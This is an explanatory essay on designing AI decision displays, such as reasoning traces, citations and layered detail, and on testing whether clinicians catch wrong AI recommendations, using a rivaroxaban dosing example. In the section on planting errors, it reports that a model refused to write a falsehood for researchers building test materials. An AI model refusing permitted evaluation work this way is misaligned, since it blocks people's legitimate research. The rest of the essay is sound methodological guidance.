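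A trace is more useful to the person making the decision when everything needed to check it is on the screen. A pharmacist who asks how the software converted a weekly dose to a daily one can follow two lines of arithmetic, and a lawyer can compare each step of an argument about a contract with the clauses beside it. But they still have to want to check, and the LSAT participants show that having the whole problem on hand isn't enough.

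A borrower or patient who asks why a decision went against them should not get the model's written reasoning as the explanation. Regulation B requires a lender to give the actual reasons for its decision, and the written reasoning may leave one out. The lender needs a record of which factors affected the score, and can use it to write the letter to the borrower.

When a builder does show reasoning, a few plain steps are better than a narrative. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes splitting an answer into self-contained steps with labels such as "premise" and "partial", and letting the user work with them in an interactive display. The model then writes an updated answer that keeps the correct earlier steps. For the wrong rivaroxaban dose, the display could look like this:

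| Step | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Creatinine 1.0 mg/dL, measured a year ago | Laboratory record |
| Premise | Newer result available: 1.6 mg/dL, measured today, not used | Laboratory record |
| Partial result | Clearance 60.3 mL/min | Dosing function |
| Premise | 20 mg above 50 mL/min, otherwise 15 mg | US label |
| Final result | 20 mg once a day | Dosing function |

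Software should fill in the values and sources from the log. Its most important job is to search for newer results and show them, because readers are poor at noticing what a trace leaves out. If a value in the model's trace differs from the one in the log, the software should flag the mismatch for someone to review and withhold the dose until they have.

The builder should also remove sentences such as "I am confident in this dose" unless the system's measured accuracy on similar patients supports them. Statements about missing or outdated data should stay. The physician can then replace 1.0 with 1.6 and have the function recalculate the dose.

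## Arranging sources and detail so that users check them

The physician can replace last year's creatinine value only if she notices that it is old. She may miss this even if the display contains everything she needs to see it, because most people who get an AI answer with sources never open any of them.

### What people do with sources

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer, and some saw five. For nearly half of those who saw citations, the study's website replaced the links with ones from other people's questions. One citation raised trust as much as five, and even random citations raised it, though less than relevant ones did.

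Participants could rest the mouse on a citation to see its web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%, and 114 of the 197 people given citations never did.

Participants placed less trust in the answers they had checked. Checking may have removed some undeserved trust, since people who had checked answers with random citations trusted them no more than answers without citations. But participants chose what to check, and people are more likely to check an answer they already doubt. Ding and colleagues favor this explanation. They didn't record which answers were correct, so their study can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake.

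Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each question had two possible answers, one of them known to be correct. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented AI called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real and relevant sources, some with both and some with neither.

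| Participants who agreed with Theta | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

(Without help, people agreed more with the wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people agree more with the AI system, Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with its right answers and lowered agreement with its wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who had sources but didn't open them answered correctly 24.2% of the time. Those who opened one were correct 37.0% of the time, so nearly two thirds of their answers still repeated Theta's mistake even though the source was good.

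In this experiment, adding an explanation to answers that already showed sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 percentage points and with wrong ones by 8.7. If the same increases held for a system that is right 95% of the time, the explanation would prevent about 62 wrongful rejections per 1,000 answers and lead users to accept about four more errors. It would be worth adding unless accepting an error does more than about 14 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, which may well be the case with rivaroxaban. The calculation is rough, because people would presumably treat a more accurate system differently.

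Some of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that revealed the mistake. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, which is lower than the 83.3% for other wrong answers but still a majority.

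The interface in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) splits an AI answer into separate claims and matches them with claims and evidence in the source papers. Teal cards show the relevant claims from the papers that the answer includes, and red cards show those it leaves out. In the study, 26 researchers at NASA edited two AI-written drafts about Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface that showed the source passage behind a highlighted sentence.

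With PaperTrail, trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but the researchers changed no more of the text. Their final versions scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler interface, on a scale where 1 means no edits. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that time pressure and clutter kept people from acting on their doubts. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, the system took around 90 seconds to answer a question, and some participants complained that windows showed only a line or two at a time.

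Another possibility is that the drafts needed few changes. They contained no planted errors, so nobody knows how many edits a careful reader should have made. Someone who checked every claim and found no errors would get the same score as someone who checked nothing. The fall in trust is also hard to interpret. A short answer about four papers has to leave out most of their contents, so the red cards may have made some good answers look bad.

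A few words of doubt may be enough to make people check a source. In the pilot study *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, written for a 2025 workshop, Sohn, Hong and Park used a chatbot that began some of its answers to quiz questions with "I'm not sure". People opened the citation for 70% of these answers and 30% of the others. After opening a citation, they accepted the answer 58% of the time if the citation was on topic and 16% of the time if it was not.

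The pilot had only six participants, and its results are hard to reconcile. Pooled across all trials, the published rates imply that people accepted nearly every answer whose unopened citation was off-topic but only about 62% of those whose unopened citation was on-topic, even though they couldn't have known which was which. Half of the answers were correct regardless of the citation, so people who rejected an answer because of its citation were sometimes rejecting a correct one. The effect on whether people opened citations is large enough to justify a proper experiment, but it's too early for builders to rely on it.

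### From an unopened source to a corrected answer

A source can prevent an error only if the reader opens it, notices that it doesn't fit the conclusion, and acts on the mismatch. Most of Ding's and Kim's participants didn't open any sources, and many of Kim's who did either didn't find the mistake or didn't believe it. PaperTrail put the evidence beside the answer and made people more wary, but they had little time to act on it. If Sohn's result holds up, stating a doubt gets more people to open the source, the step most of them skip.

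Citations raised trust in Ding's study and reduced overreliance in Kim's, which can seem to conflict. But Kim and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their final answers. On the questions that Theta got wrong, sources alone raised that confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although most people had accepted Theta's wrong answer. Seeing a source probably reassures almost everyone, including the majority who don't read it and so get no help from its contents.

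Users opened few references in another study as well. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5.

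People describe themselves as more diligent than the other studies suggest. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and only 39 said they never verify answers. This is consistent with the other studies, since someone who checks one answer in ten does verify sometimes. In the paper's interviews, one person said she would click on a source, but probably not if she were in a rush. Physicians are often in a rush, though none of these studies tested them on their own patients.

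In the formula for when a check is worth doing, q is the chance that the reader catches an error. If a detail is behind a click, q is the share of readers who click multiplied by the share of those who notice the detail and act on it. Suppose the date of the creatinine value is one click away, 10% of physicians click, and 90% of those notice the date and act on it. Then q is 9%. If the date is next to the dose and only half of physicians notice it and act, q is 50%. Improving the hidden part can't raise q above 10% unless more physicians click.

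### Soundness and completeness

PaperTrail's users found it cluttered, so a builder can't put everything next to the dose. The builder needs to know which details can be left out of view without misleading the reader.

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished an explanation's *soundness*, the extent to which each part of it is true of the system, from its *completeness*, the extent to which it covers the whole system. A short explanation can fall short on either. "The faulty software used a creatinine of 1.0" is sound but incomplete, because it omits the date. "Patients with a creatinine above 1.2 get 15 mg" is unsound, because that limit applies only to a man of this age and weight.

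They tested both properties on 17 people who listened to songs chosen by a music recommender. Participants got paper sheets explaining the choices, and the soundness and completeness of these explanations varied between groups. Afterwards, the researchers scored how well each person understood the recommender. Three of the four best scores came from the group with the soundest and most complete explanations. The researchers had expected a medium amount of both to work best, but most people in that group scored near the bottom.

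Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People with sound but incomplete sheets studied the complicated details of single songs and learned little about how the system worked overall. People with complete but oversimplified sheets thought the explanations were wrong. One couldn't understand why the system kept giving loudness as its reason. This group gave the three lowest ratings for trust in the explanations.

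The groups had only four or five members, and each person had up to two hours and nothing else to do. The researchers also measured how well people understood the recommender in general, which is closer to an auditor's task than a physician's. The study therefore supports giving auditors the full record, but it doesn't show that a physician needs it before prescribing. For her, the more useful lesson is that a short display should leave details out rather than replace them with a simpler but false explanation.

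It should also show her what information the software did not use. Every participant at some point thought the recommender had information it didn't, such as a song's lyrics or the tone of the singer's voice, although one of the sheets listed all of its inputs. A physician could just as easily assume that the dosing software checks for drug interactions, so if it doesn't, the display should show that.

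### Detail on request

Kulesza and colleagues suggested showing concrete explanations first and offering more abstract ones on request. Interface designers call this *progressive disclosure*. Ben Shneiderman's well-known rule for displaying data, "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand", guided the design of PaperTrail. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) cites a 2018 paper by Springer and Whittaker that used progressive disclosure to make systems transparent.

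Newer work has mostly adopted the idea without testing its main promise. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) plans a short, plain-language explanation that opens onto the text behind it and then onto more technical detail, but its evaluation is still to come. *Less or More* (2025) tested the idea with 44 people who received AI recommendations on very small screens. In one version, the system presented the explanation differently depending on its confidence in the recommendation. People liked the control this version gave them, but it took extra effort and improved their trust and satisfaction less than an always-visible explanation.

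That result doesn't count heavily against layers, because more trust isn't the goal, but it does confirm that even a small extra step has a drawback. None of this work measured whether people catch more wrong conclusions when the detail comes in layers. The case for a layered display rests on evidence that people rarely open things and are put off by clutter. This makes it a sensible starting design, but a builder still has to test it.

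### Three layers for one dose

For the dosing software, a layered display could look like this:

| Layer | Contents | How the reader reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion and decisive facts | Dose, creatinine value with its date, any other result that would change the dose | Always visible |
| Passages and rows | Recent creatinine results with the one used marked, the sentence from the label, the calculation | One click, in the same window |
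| Full record | Identifiers, versions, query, code, model version, passages retrieved but not used | Separate page, for auditors |

This follows the FDA's advice to put the information most relevant to the decision first. The rest of the design depends mainly on making the second layer easy to open and quick to read.

The second layer should contain the evidence itself, so that the physician doesn't have to look for it on another site. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives several reasons for keeping the evidence in boxes inside the window during its fact-checking experiment. Nobody could edit or remove the evidence while the experiment ran, and participants were less likely to do their own research. The software could also log who opened a box, which a hospital will want to know about its own display.

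The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred sources that drop down within the answer to ones that pop up over it. They also wanted short excerpts tied to particular claims, because an excerpt shows which part of the source the answer used. Eight interviews are weak evidence about users in general, but an excerpt does save readers from having to search the source for the relevant passage.

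A link is also better than an offer to provide one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of 489,283 exchanges with chatbots, separates answers that link to the evidence from those that only offer to find it or leave the user to ask. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions. It provided sources in 17 of 48 tasks, and participants rarely asked for sources until the researchers showed them examples of such requests.

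Any explanation written by the model should come below the sources. Kim and colleagues suggest this order because people were slightly less likely to open sources when an explanation was present, though that difference could be due to chance.

Builders should leave a confidence score out of the first layer unless they can state exactly what it measures. Warren's interviewees took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or how closely it followed its source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

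### The flip test

The first layer has room for only a few facts. A useful rule is to show the inputs that could plausibly be wrong by enough to reverse the conclusion.

To apply it, let f be the calculation that turns the inputs x₁ to xₙ into a recommendation. For each input xᵢ, the builder lists the values Pᵢ that the true value could plausibly have. The input belongs in the first layer if there is some value v in Pᵢ for which

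f(x₁, …, v, …, xₙ) ≠ f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ)

The result of f has to be the dose and not the creatinine clearance, because every small change in an input alters the clearance. For the man of 78 who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL today, the software recommends 15 mg:

| Input | Value used | The dose becomes 20 mg if it is | Could it plausibly be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1.6 mg/dL | below about 1.21 mg/dL | Yes, his file contains another result of 1.0 |
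| Weight | 70 kg | above about 93 kg | No, he would have to be 23 kg heavier than recorded |
| Age | 78 | below about 58 | No, he would have to be 20 years younger than recorded |

The creatinine value and its date come first because the physician can't check them by looking at the man. An error of similar size in any of the three inputs would change the conclusion. His creatinine would have to be 25% lower, his age 26% lower, or his weight 33% higher, but she can see at a glance that he is neither 57 nor 95 kg.

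The list of plausible values should cover measurement error, every other value of the same item in the patient's file, and common slips such as entering pounds as kilograms. The other values matter because using the wrong result is a more dangerous mistake than measurement error. If the builder allowed only for a 10% laboratory error, creatinine could range from 1.44 to 1.76. The dose is 15 mg throughout that range, so the test would wrongly leave creatinine out.

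The range should also widen as a measurement gets older. Suppose the software reads last night's copy of the database, where the only result is 1.0 from a year ago. It recommends 20 mg, and the dose would change if creatinine were above 1.21, which is 21% higher. A man's creatinine could easily have risen that much in a year. Under this test, the old date therefore goes in the first layer, even though the software has no record of a newer result.

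The same test works for inputs that aren't numbers. Rivaroxaban has other doses for other conditions, so a wrong diagnosis could change the recommendation, and "atrial fibrillation" is worth showing briefly on the screen. An error in the 50 mL/min threshold could also change the recommendation, if the correct figure were below 37.7. But software can check the threshold against the current label, so the threshold can go in the second layer.

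Testing one input at a time misses changes that alter the dose only in combination. If the man's creatinine were 1.4 or his weight were 82 kg, the dose would stay at 15 mg, but if both were true, his clearance would be 50.4 and the dose would be 20 mg. Ordinary code can try thousands of combinations in a moment, so the builder should at least test every pair.

When clearance is close to the threshold, a small change in almost any input can change the recommended dose. With a creatinine of 1.18, the man's clearance would be 51.1, and losing 2 kg would change the recommendation. Listing every input that could do this would be accurate but unhelpful. It would be better to write "Clearance 51, just above the limit of 50", so that the physician can see the result is close and decide whether to repeat the measurement.

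The most important fact about a conclusion drawn from tables may be what the calculation left out. The pharmacist's figure of 4%, for example, came from 12 overdoses among 300 patients, with another 100 left out. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever the share is above 5%. Nine overdoses among the missing 100 would raise it to 21 out of 400, or 5.25%. The number of patients left out should therefore appear beside the 4%, before the formula and the code.

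If a language model reads the file and writes the dose directly, there is no function f to call. The builder can instead change a value in a copy of the file and ask the model again, which takes one model call per change. As with the altered drug label, a dose that stays the same when it should change is a worse problem than the layout.

### A thin display, a full one and one that works

A display can be too thin to reveal anything:

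> Rivaroxaban 15 mg once a day with the evening meal.
>
> Based on kidney function. Sources: patient record, US label.

If the software had used last year's creatinine, only the dose would be different. Judging by Ding's results, the two sources would make the wrong dose more believable.

The opposite mistake is to print everything:

> Rivaroxaban 15 mg once a day with the evening meal. Male, 78, 70 kg (3 December 2026), atrial fibrillation, no known allergies. Laboratory result CR-20418, version 1, creatinine 1.6 mg/dL, measured 3 December 2026, 08:10, retrieved 14:32. Previous result 1.0 mg/dL, December 2025. Query: newest final creatinine result for this patient. Cockcroft-Gault function, version 2: (140 − 78) × 70 / (72 × 1.6) = 37.7 mL/min. Threshold 50 mL/min, US label for Xarelto, revision of March 2026, dosing table. Language model 4.1, temperature 0. Confidence 97%. Reasoning: The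 patient has reduced kidney function, which means that…

Both creatinine values are listed with their dates, and an auditor could use every item. But a physician would have to know what to look for, and the confidence score gives her a reason to stop checking.

The following version uses the flip test to choose what to show:

> Rivaroxaban 15 mg once a day with the evening meal
>
> Creatinine 1.6 mg/dL, measured today. Newest result in the laboratory's records as of 14:32.
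>
> A year ago it was 1.0 mg/dL, which would have meant 20 mg.
>
> Also used: age 78, weight 70 kg, atrial fibrillation. Not checked: interacting drugs.
>
> [Laboratory results, label and calculation] [Full record]

It is much shorter than the full version, and each line could change what the physician does. She can see from the year-old result how the software could have gone wrong and that the man's kidney function has worsened.

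The display has to work when the software is wrong, so a builder should also draw it for that case:

> Rivaroxaban 20 mg once a day with the evening meal
>
> Creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL when measured a year ago.
>
> A newer result, measured today, is 1.6 mg/dL, which would mean a dose of 15 mg.

She no longer has to remember a laboratory value or open anything to see the problem. This requires a separate piece of code to search for other results, because the code that picked the wrong one can't be relied on to report it. When the search finds a newer result that changes the dose, the display could also ask her to choose between the two results before it shows any dose.

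### How layers fail

The most common failure will be that nobody opens the second layer. A builder should assume this and ask, for each of the most harmful errors, whether the physician could catch it from the first layer alone. If she couldn't, the fact that would reveal the error has to move to the first layer, or software has to check it for her. The builder can use logs from the first weeks of use to see how often physicians open the second layer. A low number isn't necessarily bad, because physicians have less reason to open it if the first layer already shows them what they need.

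A layer of detail that users never open can also do harm, because its presence alone reassures them. Ding's participants trusted answers more when citations were attached, even if the citations came from a different question. A button that reads "Sources (5)" can mislead users in the same way. With a label such as "Laboratory report, 3 December", the reader at least knows what she would find. One citation raised trust as much as five did, so a builder gains little by adding more just to look credible. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) also argues that citations should focus on the most important information, because too many can make people's decisions less accurate.

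The second layer should open by itself when data conflict, such as when two results lead to different doses. Some builders will want it to open when the model's confidence is low instead, but that would not have helped the man on rivaroxaban, because the software chose last year's creatinine with high confidence.

Warnings lose their effect if they appear all the time. Sohn's participants opened more citations after reading "I'm not sure", but only over a single session, and physicians who read those words above every dose would soon learn to skip them. The flip test helps keep warnings rare. Two creatinine results for the same patient will almost always differ a little, so a warning about any difference would appear for nearly everyone. If the old and new results lead to different doses for only 5% of patients, the flip test would limit the warning to those patients. The warning can also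 state the reason for the doubt, which gives the physician something to check.

A layered display can fail even careful readers if the builder overlooked the input that matters. The flip test covers only the inputs on the builder's list, so if nobody included the diagnosis, the first layer won't mention it. To look for such gaps, the builder can collect real cases in which a physician overrode the software and check whether the fact that changed her mind was on the screen.

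## Testing whether users can tell sound conclusions from unsound ones

The layered display for the rivaroxaban dose seems like it would expose an old creatinine value, but a builder has to test it to find out. The builder shows physicians a series of recommendations, some of them wrong, and records which ones they accept.

### Setting up the test

The participants should be people who will use the system, working under about as much time pressure as they would on the job. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Experience matters even among professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of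 the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. A hospital that tested only senior physicians would probably underestimate how often its junior ones accept a wrong dose.

The first ten suggestions the radiologists saw were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Other tests should follow this order, because users of a good system also encounter its errors after a run of correct answers. The share of wrong cases must be high enough to keep the test short but low enough not to make participants unusually suspicious. At a 5% error rate, a test would need 200 cases to produce ten errors, but a physician who finds every other dose wrong will be more suspicious than she would be in her clinic. About a quarter seems reasonable, and the builder shouldn't tell participants the figure.

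Each wrong case should contain one planted error and have a twin without it. If half the participants see the flawed version and half see the twin, the difficulty of the case can't explain the difference. For the dosing display, the errors could be these:

| Planted error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale value | The software uses last year's creatinine | The date, or the newer result |
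| Wrong row | It uses the creatinine of another patient with the same surname | The patient number beside the result |
| Source that doesn't support the claim | It cites the dosing table for another condition | The quoted passage |
| Omitted contrary evidence | It leaves out a report of a serious bleed last week | The rest of the file |

The planted error has to change what the physician should do. If the old and new creatinine both lead to 15 mg, accepting the dose is correct for this patient even though the software made a mistake, so such cases need a separate count.

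Omissions are the hardest errors to plant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes. Of these attempts, 55 failed their checks, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Omissions still belong in the test, because AI reviewers can miss them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the seven that every AI reviewer missed were all omissions. Physicians may be better than AI at catching omissions, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught them about as often as factual errors.

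Ordinary code should insert the errors instead of a model. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a model refused when they told it to state a falsehood about the test materials. They also recommend including statements that are surprising but true, because people who distrust everything would score well on a test that counts only the errors they catch. For example, one of the correct doses could be for a patient whose creatinine really has doubled in a week. Each participant should judge many cases, since people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they get.

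Participants should then prescribe the dose, change it or look something up, as they would at work. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a study that took this approach. Twenty primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients, and the researchers checked whether the physicians had removed the planted errors before sending the replies. Asking "Is this draft correct?" would have prompted the physicians to look for errors.

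Studies should reward correct decisions, because participants otherwise have little reason to check the AI's conclusions. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reports that only a little over half of the 88 studies that described their payments offered a bonus on top of base pay. The bonus should also reflect how much harm each kind of mistake would cause. If a participant loses no more for accepting a wrong dose than for rejecting a right one, she has no reason to guard more against the first mistake, as she would with a patient. But rewards have limits. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know, and higher stakes made no significant difference.

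Software should record how long each decision takes and which details the participant opens. The time is the audit effort, which the builder needs to know to decide whether a check is worth the time it takes. Peh and colleagues record time but leave it out of the score, because someone who sends the AI's work without reading it is always the fastest.

### Why ratings can't replace the test

Asking physicians whether they trust the display would be much easier than testing whether they catch errors, but a survey alone can miss the errors they overlook. In the study of draft replies, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, yet they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025).

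Ratings can also mislead in the other direction. PaperTrail lowered researchers' trust without changing how much they edited. A builder couldn't have predicted how people relied on the AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) from their trust ratings alone. People who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong suggestions about the source of carbohydrates in a meal, but trust had no clear relation to how far they relied on its overall recommendations.

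### Acceptance of right answers, acceptance of wrong answers and false trust

A user can accept or reject a conclusion, and the conclusion can be right or wrong, which makes four outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports them separately as well as combining them into one accuracy score. The score alone wouldn't show whether a display prevented dangerous acceptances or needless rejections. Three rates keep them apart:

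R = right conclusions accepted / all right conclusions

W = wrong conclusions accepted / all wrong conclusions

F = wrong conclusions accepted / all conclusions accepted

W is the rate of overreliance, and 1 − R is the rate of underreliance. F is *false trust*, the chance that a conclusion is wrong given that the user accepted it. F depends on how often the system errs as well as on the user. If a share e of all conclusions is wrong,

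F = eW / (eW + (1 − e)R)

A physician who accepts every dose has a false trust of 50% in a test where half the doses are wrong and 5% in a clinic where one in 20 is wrong, even though she behaves the same way in both. A vendor could therefore report very low false trust for users who never check anything.

R and W can also rise together because people have become more willing to accept whatever they see. Peh and colleagues separate this willingness from the ability to tell right from wrong, using a measure from signal detection theory. Written in terms of the two acceptance rates, it is

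d′ = Φ⁻¹(R) − Φ⁻¹(W)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. If users accept wrong conclusions as often as right ones, d′ is zero, no matter how many they accept.

None of these measures shows whether the system changed anyone's mind, because a physician may accept a dose she would have chosen anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts only cases in which the person's first decision differed from the AI's. It estimates the effect from a control group without AI when participants made no first decision. The control group is better for testing a display, since making physicians commit to a dose first would change how they read the display.

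### Five kinds of explanation compared

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether high school graduates could tell correct AI answers from wrong ones. The questions were mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Participants could follow the problems but mostly couldn't solve them. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

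The study had five groups of 25. One saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was right, or a *two-sided explanation*. For this last one, a model wrote up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not be, without being told which was true.

The paper gives each group's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, and its recall, which is R. Since half the answers were wrong, W follows from them:

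W = R × (1 − precision) / precision

Participants accepted 55% of wrong answers when they saw the reasoning trace (0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579) and 53% when they saw the answer alone (0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533). The trace raised acceptance of right answers much more, from 61% to 76%. Another table in the paper gives the acceptance rates directly, and it shows no difference for wrong answers. The two tables would agree if the precision and recall table left out one participant from every group except the two-sided one.

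These are the directly reported rates, with d′ calculated from them:

| | Answer alone | Reasoning trace | Trace summary | One-sided explanation | Two-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (R) | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted (W) | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| False trust (F) | 47.3% | 41.9% | 43.6% | 43.9% | 40.9% |
| Correct judgments | 53.1% | 60.5% | 57.5% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
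| d′ | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Rated helpful | – | 56.5% | 64.0% | 83.0% | 72.4% |

### Do traces persuade without informing?

In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People who saw the trace judged as many answers correctly as people who saw both sides. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", but these results don't support that conclusion for traces, because text that only persuaded would also have raised acceptance of wrong answers.

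The paper also says that only the two-sided explanation increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. The trace summary did both too, but its effects were smaller. The conclusion fits the one-sided explanation somewhat better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by four points, though acceptance of right answers rose by 14.

The best format in this table depends on the measure. The trace has the highest R, the two-sided explanation has the lowest W, and they tie on correct judgments. Users found the one-sided explanation the most helpful, but it led them to accept the most wrong answers. They seem to have found explanations helpful when they agreed with the answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose trace they called helpful and 35.6% of the others, and they judged the others more accurately.

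The choice should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the same acceptance rates held for software that is right 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, people who saw the trace would accept about 69 more right ones than people who saw both sides, and between three and four more wrong ones. The two-sided explanation would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

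### How a two-sided explanation works

Going by the paper's rates, people who saw the two-sided explanation accepted 110 of 192 answers, the same number as people who saw only the answer, so the explanation didn't make them more suspicious overall. But they accepted seven more correct answers and seven fewer wrong ones.

The arguments against an answer can be weak. In the paper's example, the AI had correctly evaluated an integral, and the case against it mostly listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who can do the integral learns nothing from this. Among participants who said they knew the answer at once, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who saw both sides. These subgroups were small, but the result may be relevant to physicians, who also often know the answer.

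Builders could also show the case against a conclusion only when users seem likely to accept it too easily. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which such *counter-explanations* reduced overreliance, and tests giving them only when a user's trust is high. For a drug dose, the counter-explanation should consist of facts from the patient's file, such as today's creatinine of 1.6.

### What the significance tests show

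Each of the paper's tests compares one group with the two-sided group, so none compares the trace with the answer alone. A rough calculation from the counts puts the trace's effect on R between 2 and 28 percentage points, and its effect on W between −14 and +14. The trace may therefore have made overreliance considerably worse or better. These ranges are too narrow because the calculation treats each judgment as independent.

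The result for the two-sided explanation is also less certain than it looks. In a regression, it produced more correct judgments than the answer alone (p = 0.032). But the paper reports the difference as 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +17.0, which includes zero. A plain comparison of the counts (116 of 192 correct against 102 of 192) gives a p-value of about 0.15. The regression allows for differences between participants, which would normally make the result less certain, so the 0.032 is hard to explain.

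People also accepted wrong answers more often after a one-sided explanation than after a two-sided one. The regression gives p = 0.017, but the interval for the effect size again includes zero. The paper makes 15 such comparisons, so one could easily fall below 0.05 by chance.

Builders therefore have good reason to test the two-sided explanation themselves, but it is not an established remedy. The study also provides little evidence against reasoning traces. The reason to keep them out of the physician's first view comes from the other experiments, such as the one with LSAT problems, where a summary raised trust without improving scores.

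### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose a builder hopes that a new display will reduce acceptance of wrong doses from 50% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.4, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 judgments of wrong doses per group. Judgments of right doses don't count towards this number. Palod and colleagues had at most 100 per group, which gives only about a 30% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%. With 100 per group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 19 points, from 50% to 31%.

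The formula assumes independent judgments, but a trusting physician will tend to accept several wrong doses and a suspicious one will reject several. If each person judges m wrong doses and the correlation between her judgments is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each physician judges four wrong doses and the correlation between judgments by the same physician is 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, meaning the test needs 1.6 times as many judgments as it would if they were all independent. The builder then needs 616 judgments from 154 physicians in each group, and few hospitals could recruit that many.

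A better plan is to have every physician use both displays, on different cases and in random order, so that her general tendency to trust or doubt cancels out. With the same correlation and ten wrong doses per display, a little over 30 physicians would be enough if the new display helps them all about equally. However, a physician who learns from one display to look for the date will also look for it in the other. The builder can check for this by comparing only results from the first display each physician used.

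Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer judgments. If putting the creatinine date beside the dose cut acceptance of wrong doses from 80% to 40%, about 20 judgments per group would be enough to detect the change. A display that makes an error obvious should have an effect of this size, so if a small test finds nothing, that is a reason to redesign the display before running a larger test. The builder should still include enough correct doses to notice if physicians have started rejecting them.

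### What to monitor after release

In daily use, nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong, so a record of overrides shows little by itself about how well users judge them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports from audit logs that 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the AI-drafted messages they received. That figure doesn't show whether they were right to ignore the rest.

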